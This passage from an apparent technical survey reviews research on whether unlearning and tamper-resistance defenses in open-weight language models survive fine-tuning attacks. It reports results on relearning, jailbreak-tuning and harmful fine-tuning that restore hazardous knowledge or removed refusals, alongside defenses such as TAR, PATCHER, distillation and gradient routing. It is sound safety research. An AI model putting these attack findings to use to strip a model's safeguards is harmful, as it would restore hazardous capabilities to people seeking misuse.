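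In December 2024, Che, Casper and colleagues reported that 50 steps of LoRA training were enough to undo leading unlearning methods (*Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*). In their longer 2025 study, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, 16 steps on at most 128 examples were enough. For that study, they applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked each resulting model with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with activations or weights. The conversation score in the table is out of 10.

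| | Hazardous biology (%) | After best prompt attack (%) | After best tampering attack (%) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
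| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Only TAR, a method built to resist retraining, kept most of the knowledge from returning, and that model could barely hold a conversation. Some of the attacks trained the models on hazardous biology papers, so the results include both recovered and newly taught knowledge. But with six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points, and one step is very unlikely to teach a model that much biology.

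Even a provider that never releases its weights can use a short round of fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what users might eventually extract with prompts. On 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues tested, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack.

### The same weakness on newer models

Work from 2026 found the same weakness in RMU, but it also found some methods that do much better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* repeated the held-out-facts test on Llama-3.1-8B, with 80% of the facts in T. It compared RMU with CIR, which removes shared directions from each update and was combined here with a loss on MLP outputs. It also added a technique of its own, minor component unlearning (MCU). Each cell shows accuracy on V before and after retraining on T.

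| | Computer security (%) | Biology (%) | Event dates (%) | MMLU after unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 46–57 |
| CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 | 65 |
| CIR with MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 | 64–65 |

After CIR with MCU, the retrained model scored not far above guessing and had lost almost no general knowledge. The paper reports that MCU also reduced recovery on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B. As in Deeb and Roger's design, the unlearning directly targeted the facts in V, so the results provide little evidence about knowledge that a forget set doesn't cover.

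The paper's explanation for the difference starts from how activations vary. On the forget set, a few directions account for most of the variation, and many examples share them. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes activations along these directions. In a linearized model of training, the share of a change along direction $k$ that retraining reverses after $t$ steps is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t},$$

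where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. When retraining has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. MCU leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss, so more of the change goes into directions that retraining reverses slowly. In a test of this idea, leaving out middle-ranked or random directions instead of the dominant ones gave less protection.

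A model can also seem to resist retraining because it no longer works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained an average of 27 points of accuracy across biology and computer security. Some of the others recovered little, but their general behavior had already collapsed. A recovery figure therefore needs an accompanying measure of general ability.

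### Which harmless data bring facts back

Customers can bring a suppressed behavior back by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data, but findings differ on which data does this. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on general instructions, with none of the forgotten content, restored some of what it had unlearned. *Beyond Forgetting*, which used methods related to RMU, reports that a few examples related to the forget set fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. But in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking failed after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, so which data restores a behavior may depend on the unlearning method.

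Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that whether further training brings a suppressed behavior back depends more on the sentence form of the new data than on its topic. Researchers had assumed that data on a similar topic posed the greatest risk. An influential earlier comparison had trained for one pass over each dataset, so larger datasets got more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery along the way, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless filler text brought back about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

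Yoon and colleagues then made Llama-2-7B forget the names of invented authors from TOFU and tested two datasets for further training. The first contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions about the names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions. The second dataset consistently brought back more of the forgotten names, even though the first included those names in its questions and answers. Training on similar sentences probably restores the model's tendency to answer that kind of question. If so, a customer could undo unlearning by training the model on questions and answers in the same format as the forgotten ones. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning. However, the model had learned about the authors through fine-tuning, so the effect may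 differ for facts learned in pretraining.

### A weight edit that survives while its effect fades

Developers want to remove behaviors as well as facts. Glass and colleagues tested two behaviors, refusing harmful requests and writing long answers, in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote steering edits into the weights, one to suppress refusals and one to shorten answers, and then gave each model ordinary further training to see whether the suppressed behavior returned. Developers normally want to keep refusal, but it's easy to measure, and the same question applies to unwanted behaviors.

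Each edited model went through two kinds of training, in separate runs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained it to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model wrote its own responses and a second model scored them. Both could change all the weights. Each cell in the table gives the value for the original model, the edited model, the edited model after SFT and the edited model after RLHF.

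| | Harmful requests refused (%) | Average length of brief answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 / 8 / 63 / 8 | 82 / 53 / 53 / 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 / 1 / 51 / 1 | 170 / 85 / 70 / 77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 / 4 / 45 / 3 | 130 / 76 / 64 / 75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 / 12 / 86 / 14 | 31 / 17 / 27 / 15 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 / 4 / 62 / 10 | 127 / 72 / 128 / 75 |

Glass and colleagues measure how much of the effect survives as

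$$P = \frac{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{trained}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{edited}}},$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate, or the answer length in the brevity experiment. A value of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means the model is back where it started. For refusals, the average was 0.31 after SFT and 0.98 after RLHF, so the edit lost 69% of its effect in one case and 2% in the other. For brevity, the averages were 0.73 and 1.03.

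SFT alone doesn't explain the return of refusals, because the same training raised the average refusal rate of unedited models only from 90% to 94%. SOLAR is a partial exception, since the refusal rate of its unedited version rose from 60% to 79%. The edited version, at 62% after the same training, still refused less than the unedited one.

Only about 0.1% of the SFT examples were refusals, or roughly 260 out of 262,144. The RLHF data had a similar share of harmful prompts, but training used only the prompts, not the refusals paired with them. An edited model seldom refuses, so it probably produced few refusals for the scoring model to reward.

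This doesn't show that RLHF weakens the effect less than SFT does, because the two used different datasets, SFT ran for 1,024 steps and RLHF for about 420, and the main learning rate in SFT was ten times as high. Glass and colleagues therefore don't compare them formally. They also never varied the share of refusals in the data, so it is plausible but untested that those examples caused the recovery. The brevity results fit this explanation less well, since SOLAR lost the whole effect even though few examples in the SFT data directly opposed short answers.

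To see whether training had undone the edit itself, Glass and colleagues compared the weights before and after. If $d$ is the steering direction, the row vector $d^\top W$ describes what a matrix writes along $d$. Their vector recovery ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{trained}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{original}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}.$$

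After training, $d^\top W$ recovered an average of 0.4% of its original length over all 20 runs, and never more than 2%. A stricter measure counts only changes that point back toward the original weights. Suppose $d^\top W$ was (3, 4) originally, (0, 0) after the edit and (0.04, −0.03) after training. Its length has recovered from 0 to 0.05, which is 1% of the original 5. But the new vector is at right angles to the original, so training has reversed none of the edit. By this measure, training reversed 0.09% of the edit on average and 0.79% at most.

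Training changed the weights along $d$ about 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but mostly in a pattern unlike the original one.

### How training can work around an edit

A behavior can return while the edit that removed it stays almost intact. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses when the sum of 100 numbers reaches 1. Each number is a weight times a signal that the request is harmful, and all 100 signals equal 1. At first, one weight is 1 and the other 99 are zero. The developer sets the first weight to zero, and refusals stop. All the weights have the same gradient, so training on refusals raises them equally. Once each weight reaches 0.01, the sum is 1 again and the model refuses as before, although training has reversed only 1% of the edit.

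For this to work, the model must still recognize harmful requests and have other weights that can turn this recognition into a refusal. An edit along one direction leaves most of that in place. Glass and colleagues think their models recovered similarly, by routing around the edit.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, provide more direct evidence that an edit can lose its effect even if the edited weights don't change. They tested edits to facts in 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training. After AlphaEdit had changed 1,000 facts in Llama 2 7B, LoRA training on common-sense questions lowered the edits' success rate from 93% to 50%. More edits failed when training changed only the unedited layers than when it changed all layers.

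But an edit can fail without the old fact coming back. AlphaEdit makes a matrix respond to a particular key. If further training changes the earlier layers, the same question may no longer produce that key, and the model might then give the original answer or a new wrong one. The success rates Cheng and colleagues report don't distinguish between these cases.

The evidence that a removed behavior often remains in the weights is stronger for knowledge than for refusals. Deeb and Roger's models answered questions that their new training data couldn't have helped with, and Łucki and colleagues restored an unlearned model's knowledge without training it. The recovery of refusals could be partly re-teaching, because a few hundred examples might be enough to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it. Glass and colleagues had no such model for comparison. They also measured only the matrices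 they had edited, and didn't trace which other parts of the model produced the new refusals.

Another experiment would be to apply the original steering direction again after training. If the recovered refusals no longer depend on that direction, steering along it should have little effect. A developer who had removed an unwanted behavior would then need to find a new direction after every round of training, because repeating the old edit wouldn't work.

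## Training meant to make a removal survive attack

A few training steps undo the effects of most unlearning methods, so researchers have looked for ways to train a model to keep behaving well after someone else trains it further.

### Simulating the attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced tampering attack resistance (TAR), which runs practice attacks during the defender's own training. It starts from a model that has already unlearned the hazardous material in some ordinary way. The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how much the copy has recovered. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would recover less, throws the copy away and starts a new attack. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack $A$, the objective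 is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_A\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\right] + \lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attack has failed and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is a retain loss.

Computing an exact gradient would require tracking how each starting weight affects all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computation. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the weights from before the attack. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2 to 5, and the loss would be lower if the weight had ended at 4.9. TAR then lowers the 2 slightly, on the assumption that the weight would also end slightly lower after the attack.

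The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to give the attacker a high prediction loss, that loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but was low again in later steps. They got better results by maximizing entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. With this choice, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high through all 64 steps.

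Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 750 rounds, or 48,000 steps of simulated attack, on eight high-end processors. It would have needed much more computation without one shortcut. A 64-step attack passes through the points where shorter attacks would end, so if the program measures the loss at every fourth step, for example, one run can serve as 16 attacks of different lengths.

The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct under 26 fine-tuning attacks, which by default lasted 500 steps. The MMLU scores leave out subjects related to biology.

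| | MMLU before attack (%) | Hazardous biology before attack (%) | Hazardous biology after attacks, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR's initial unlearning only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR without initial unlearning | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The simulated attacks provided nearly all the resistance, but TAR also lowered the MMLU score by almost 13 points. With a quarter of the weight on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, the model scored 62.5% on MMLU, and attacks brought its hazardous biology score back to 39.9%. MMLU may understate the damage, since the TAR model that Che and colleagues tested could barely hold a conversation.

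Resistance also depended on which attacks the training had included. A two-stage attack that was missing from training raised the model's biology score to 58.7%. Adding a 64-step version of that attack to training lowered the score to 29.7%, even though the test attacks ran for 500 steps. TAR remained less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and some unfamiliar learning rates. A software fault initially made the test attacks use data orders that had already appeared in training. After Tamirisa and colleagues fixed it, resistance remained consistent up to 500 steps but varied with the order of the data at 1,000 steps.

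Customers could still fine-tune the protected model. Training on economics texts raised its accuracy in economics from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But attacks that failed to recover the hazardous biology knowledge usually damaged the model's general ability, so a customer whose data happened to contain some of the hazardous material could end up with a poor model.

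TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After attacks, the protected model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version of Llama.

### Four kinds of protection

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defenses, including TAR, by their training loss and finds four basic forms. Each includes an ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ that keeps the released model safe and useful, and adds something meant to preserve safety during an attack. In the formulas below, $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the model's loss on tasks that measure general ability, and $\mathcal{L}_h$, which an attacker tries to lower, is its loss on harmful answers.

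Some defenses try to put the model in a stable neighborhood, where small changes don't affect its behavior:

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)$$

This resembles latent adversarial training, except that $\delta$ can be a change to the weights as well as to the activations. For example, Vaccine shifts the activations, while VAA shifts the weights and emphasizes the safety examples on which the model currently does worst. The training covers only changes in the set $\Delta$, and a long attack can produce a change outside that set.

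Another approach is to purge the model's internal representations of harmful text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \alpha\,R_{\text{purge}}(\theta) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$$

RepNoise, for example, has a term $R_{\text{purge}}$ that pushes the activations for harmful answers toward random noise, to leave an attacker's training with no useful features to build on. But further training can still learn new ones.

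TAR belongs with the defenses that simulate an attack and penalize its result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \mathrm{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

The simulated attack can be much shorter than TAR's. Booster takes one harmful step and penalizes the resulting fall in $\mathcal{L}_h$. CTRAP also takes one step, but then trains the attacked model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token, so that an attacker should end up with a useless model.

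The last form couples harmful learning to a loss of general ability, without simulating an attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$$

SEAM does this by training the gradients of the two losses to point in opposite directions. If $g_h$ is the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_h$ and $g_c$ that of $\mathcal{L}_c$, one attack step of size $\eta$ changes $\mathcal{L}_c$ by about $-\eta\,g_h\cdot g_c$. With $g_h = (2, 1)$, $g_c = (-1, -1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5 and raises the general loss by about 0.3. SDD aims for a similar effect through its data, training the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text in the hope that unlearning this will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested SEAM and TAR and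 found that simple attacks work against such defenses.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four forms share a weakness because the defender prepares for a limited attack, while the attacker decides how long to train once the weights are released. This doesn't tell us when a defense will fail, because protection can extend well beyond the attacks the defender simulated. The limit has to be found by training until the defense fails. TAR, for example, simulated 64-step attacks, and its models withstood many attacks of 500 steps.

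### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues did this with six defenses: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method trained to withstand small weight changes. They applied each to four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked the results at three learning rates, for 72 runs. Every attack trained a LoRA adapter on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They measured general ability and harmfulness at 21 points during each run. For harmfulness they used StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how useful they are.

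All 72 models were more harmful after training than at release. Their harmfulness scores rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

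VAA on Zephyr-7B was the clear exception, since its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But this model was already much less capable at release, answering 42.5% of the general questions correctly, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version.

Some attacks made the model more harmful but also much less accurate. Under attack, VAA on Qwen3-8B reached a harmfulness of 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241, while its general accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, roughly the level of guessing. CTRAP is supposed to make an attacked model collapse, but on Zephyr harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and accuracy also rose.

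These results are strong evidence that resistance to a short attack doesn't predict resistance to a longer one, but weaker evidence about the four forms of defense in general. Both attack-simulating methods in the test trained against only a single simulated step, so the test provides little evidence about TAR. It also included no defense that purges representations. Zloczower and colleagues adapted the unlearning method, which was designed for hazardous biology, to harmful requests. They ran each attack with only one random seed, so the smallest increases may be due to chance.

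The test also can't distinguish an attack that recovers the removed behavior from one that teaches it again. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights, since the attacker gets a compliant model either way. It matters more for hazardous knowledge, because an attacker may be unable to supply what the model would need to be taught.

### Searching for the strongest attack

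An attacker can also vary the type of attack and its settings. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering, including harmless and harmful fine-tuning and direct changes to activations. For each pair of model and attack, they searched over 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model whose score on a general test had fallen by no more than 10%.

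All 21 models had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses, including TAR, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, was usually the most damaging attack.

Taking the highest of up to 360 results favors the attacker, but a real attacker can also try many settings and keep the best. The limit on lost ability also matters because, without it, some attacked models got high harmfulness scores despite being too incapable to be of much practical help.

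TamperBench measures whether a model refuses, not whether it lacks knowledge. A model that had never learned virology could comply with every request about viruses and still give useless answers. The results therefore show that current defenses don't protect refusals against a determined attacker, but not whether a defense could stop removed knowledge from coming back.

Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of independent tests of such defenses. Papers that introduce a defense often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but other researchers have found that the best defenses withstand only several hundred. Some papers test against much less fine-tuning, such as Tian and Zhou's *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, which fine-tuned the unlearned model on at most 50 examples.

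### Longer practice attacks

If defenses fail because they practice on short attacks, one answer is to practice on longer ones. TAR can't easily do that, since it runs a new attack for every update to the defended model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a method called PATCHER that uses each attack many times. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. Then it trains the model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both with and without that change:

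$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

Fifteen rounds of this take 4,500 attack steps. Running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defense steps would take 4.5 million. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for TAR and one hour for ordinary safety training.

The researchers tested it against 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning. The next table shows how often the attacked models gave harmful answers to AdvBench, a standard set of requests, for each source of the attacker's harmful data. The simulated attacks had used other examples from BeaverTails.

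| Harmful answers after the attack (%) | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

PATCHER worked well when the attacker's data resembled the defender's, but it made almost no difference with Toxic-DPO. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, so this version may have been poorly tuned. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot, but the benefit shrank beyond that.

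This attack was also smaller than its number of steps suggests. In the standard test, only 200 of the 1,000 training examples were harmful. With four examples per step, the model was trained on harmful examples about 1,600 times, compared with 27,000 times in Zloczower and colleagues' attacks. PATCHER's protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, so it might well fail against an attack of that size. On the other hand, full fine-tuning can change the weights in more ways than the LoRA adapters that Zloczower and colleagues used.

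### Shrinking the gradients

A defender could also try to leave the attacker with gradients too small to learn from. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, do this through the gates in a model's MLPs. A gate computes $\phi(u)$ from its input $u = w^\top h$, where $w$ are its weights and $h$ is the activation entering the MLP. The gradient for $w$ is

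$$c\,\phi'(u)\,h,$$

where $c$ depends on the rest of the network. In the models they studied, $\phi(u) = u/(1+e^{-u})$. Its slope is 0.5 when $u = 0$, about −0.03 when $u = -5$ and about −0.0004 when $u = -10$. If $u$ is far enough below zero, training can hardly change the gate's weights.

To decide which gates to seal, they briefly fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject and look for gates whose inputs rise. They then go back to the original model and add a penalty,

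$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seal}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; u-\tau)^2\right],$$

that pushes the inputs of those gates below a negative threshold $\tau$ on forbidden text. An ordinary forget loss and a retain loss complete the objective.

The gradients were far from vanishing in practice. In the model examined, the average slope of the selected gates fell by only about 24% on forbidden text and by 11% on text the model was supposed to keep handling normally. The other gates also remain open, so an attacker can train the model through them.

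In one of two situations that Li and colleagues tested, the attacker tried to teach a model 200 answers about invented authors it had never encountered, using up to ten passes of full fine-tuning. They then scored, from 0 to 100, how easily the answers could be extracted from the model. When the defender had different questions about the same authors, sealing lowered the highest score on Llama-3.2-1B from 50.1 to 27.9, counting only attacks that preserved general ability. On the larger Qwen3.5-9B, sealing gave almost no protection (98.4, compared with 98.5 without it).

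In the other situation, the attacker tried to restore hazardous knowledge that Zephyr-7B had unlearned by training it for 150 steps on texts the defender hadn't used. After 125 steps, the sealed model scored 34.1% on hazardous biology and the original model scored 65.4%. A model unlearned with RMU scored 34.8% under the same attack, but other researchers have repeatedly recovered most of what RMU suppresses, so this attack is too weak to show that gradient sealing works.

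### Training a new model to imitate the unlearned one

The defenses above all leave the knowledge in the weights and try to make it hard to reach. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, instead move the wanted behavior into a model that never had the unwanted knowledge. They use distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the token probabilities of another (the teacher). For each token, the student minimizes

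$$\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$.

They first tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned Korean would also be slow to relearn it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs were nearly identical. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the English-only model, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The two imitating models gave almost the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must have come from what was left in their weights.

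The same reasoning explains why distillation can help when the teacher has only suppressed its knowledge. Suppose a teacher's weights still encode Korean, but unlearning has made it give every next token the same probability on Korean text. Its outputs would be the same if its weights contained no Korean, so a student that starts from random weights cannot learn Korean from those outputs. If the student starts as a copy of the original model, its weights already encode Korean, and it can match the teacher by only suppressing it.

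Lee and colleagues confirmed this with teachers unlearned by three methods, including gradient difference and RMU. Each student relearned the lost skill more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depends on how good the teacher is. When the task was to forget multiplication and division, the RMU teacher still answered 6.8% of those problems correctly, and it answered only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems correctly. Distillation from that teacher gave weaker results.

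Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version, called UNDO for "unlearn, noise, distill on outputs". It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new model. With $\alpha = 0$ the student starts as the unlearned model, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it starts from random weights. If $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.8 with a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.35. The amount of noise matters less than $\alpha$, and shrinking the weights can work even without noise.

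More damage made the model more resistant, but repairing it took more compute. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with $\alpha$, while for arithmetic it improved meaningfully only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining would take. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

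The attacks lasted up to 500 steps, and Lee and colleagues reported the worst result over ten learning rates. In the language experiment, 500 steps covered about 8 million tokens of Korean, compared with the billion in the original training. RepNoise and a method that trains for stability under small weight changes lost much of their protection in the longer attacks, while UNDO kept most of its protection. Still, these models had only 100 to 300 million parameters, and the attacks were much shorter than the 10,000 steps that the filtered models built by O'Brien and colleagues withstood.

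Results on a real pretrained model were weaker. For Gemma-2-2B and the hazardous biology and security questions, Lee and colleagues shrank every weight by a quarter, then distilled on text equal to 0.015% of the original training data. UNDO slowed relearning in every test, but it lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the distillation was too short. One reader who commented on their forum post, *distillation robustifies unlearning*, liked the idea but called the UNDO results underwhelming. The reader guessed that a developer could get near-perfect results with 1% of the pretraining compute by choosing more carefully where to add the noise.

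Most developers would find it hard to justify spending more than half the cost of pretraining to remove one subject. But many companies already distill their large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. If they unlearn the hazardous material in the large model first, the smaller model gets the added resistance at little extra cost, although the large model remains as easy to attack as before.

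## Routing gradients during pretraining into parameters that can be deleted

Distillation can remove knowledge because the student starts from new weights. A developer who is about to train a model from scratch can instead keep the knowledge out of the main weights. The simplest way is to filter the training data. Another way, called gradient routing, is to train on all the data, make one small set of weights learn the unwanted subject, and delete those weights at the end.

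### Filtering out whole documents

Gradient routing competes with data filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues used to train their filtered models. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology, then used a text search to flag every training document that contained at least two of these terms. In the main phase of training, they dropped all the flagged documents, 8.4% of the total. For the final phase, they also tried a milder filter that restored flagged documents if a small classifier classified them as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not visibly harm unrelated abilities.

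A filter can miss hazardous documents, which the model then learns from, and it can drop harmless documents that the model would have learned from. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Gradient routing is meant to reduce the harm from such mistakes.

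### Choosing which weights learn from a text

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. It multiplies the derivatives that ordinary training computes by a mask $\alpha$ that depends on the training example:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

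The sum covers every value $u$ that the network computes directly from $v$. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting an $\alpha$ to 0 blocks the gradient along that path. The mask doesn't affect the forward pass, so the model still uses all its weights to predict the text.

Cloud and colleagues first removed knowledge this way from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was the stories that mention forests or trees. They added extra neurons to some layers. During training, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers on selected words from forest stories, so the extra neurons did most of the learning. Then they deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

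When every forest story was labeled, filtering resisted retraining best. Gradient routing, after a correction for its lower general quality, resisted about as well as RMU, the unlearning method that makes activations on hazardous text meaningless. When some labels were missing, gradient routing reduced the model's performance on forest stories more than filtering did, both before and after retraining on 64 forest stories. It also reduced performance on other stories more, in proportion to the amount of text routed.

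They then trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of repair training on web text and 20 steps of retraining on two biology passages, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 tokens from the measurement lowered the biology figure only to 0.17, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens. But retraining on two passages is a weak test of what a determined attacker could recover.

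### Masking the gradients of weights

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). In their largest experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. The weights of these heads and neurons are the forget weights, and all the others are the retain weights. The label of the text determines what happens in each training step.

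| Text | Weights used for prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Forget weights |
| Labeled as another subject | Retain weights, with forget weights set to zero | Retain weights |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, the developer permanently sets the forget weights to zero. The model has learned to work without these weights by training on the labeled texts about other subjects.

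SGTM also differs from the original method in where it applies the mask. Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, which leaves a gap. Suppose an MLP has one retain neuron with activation $a_r$ and one forget neuron with activation $a_f$, and its output is

$$y = w_r a_r + w_f a_f.$$

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. The gradient for the retain neuron's outgoing weight $w_r$ is $g a_r$, while the gradient passed back through the neuron to earlier weights is proportional to $g w_r$. Masking the activation's gradient sets $g w_r$ to zero, which protects the weights leading into the neuron, but it leaves $g a_r$ unchanged. If $g = 0.5$ and $a_r = 2$, a biology text still produces a gradient of 1 for $w_r$. SGTM computes all the gradients as usual and then sets those for retain weights to zero, including the one for $w_r$.

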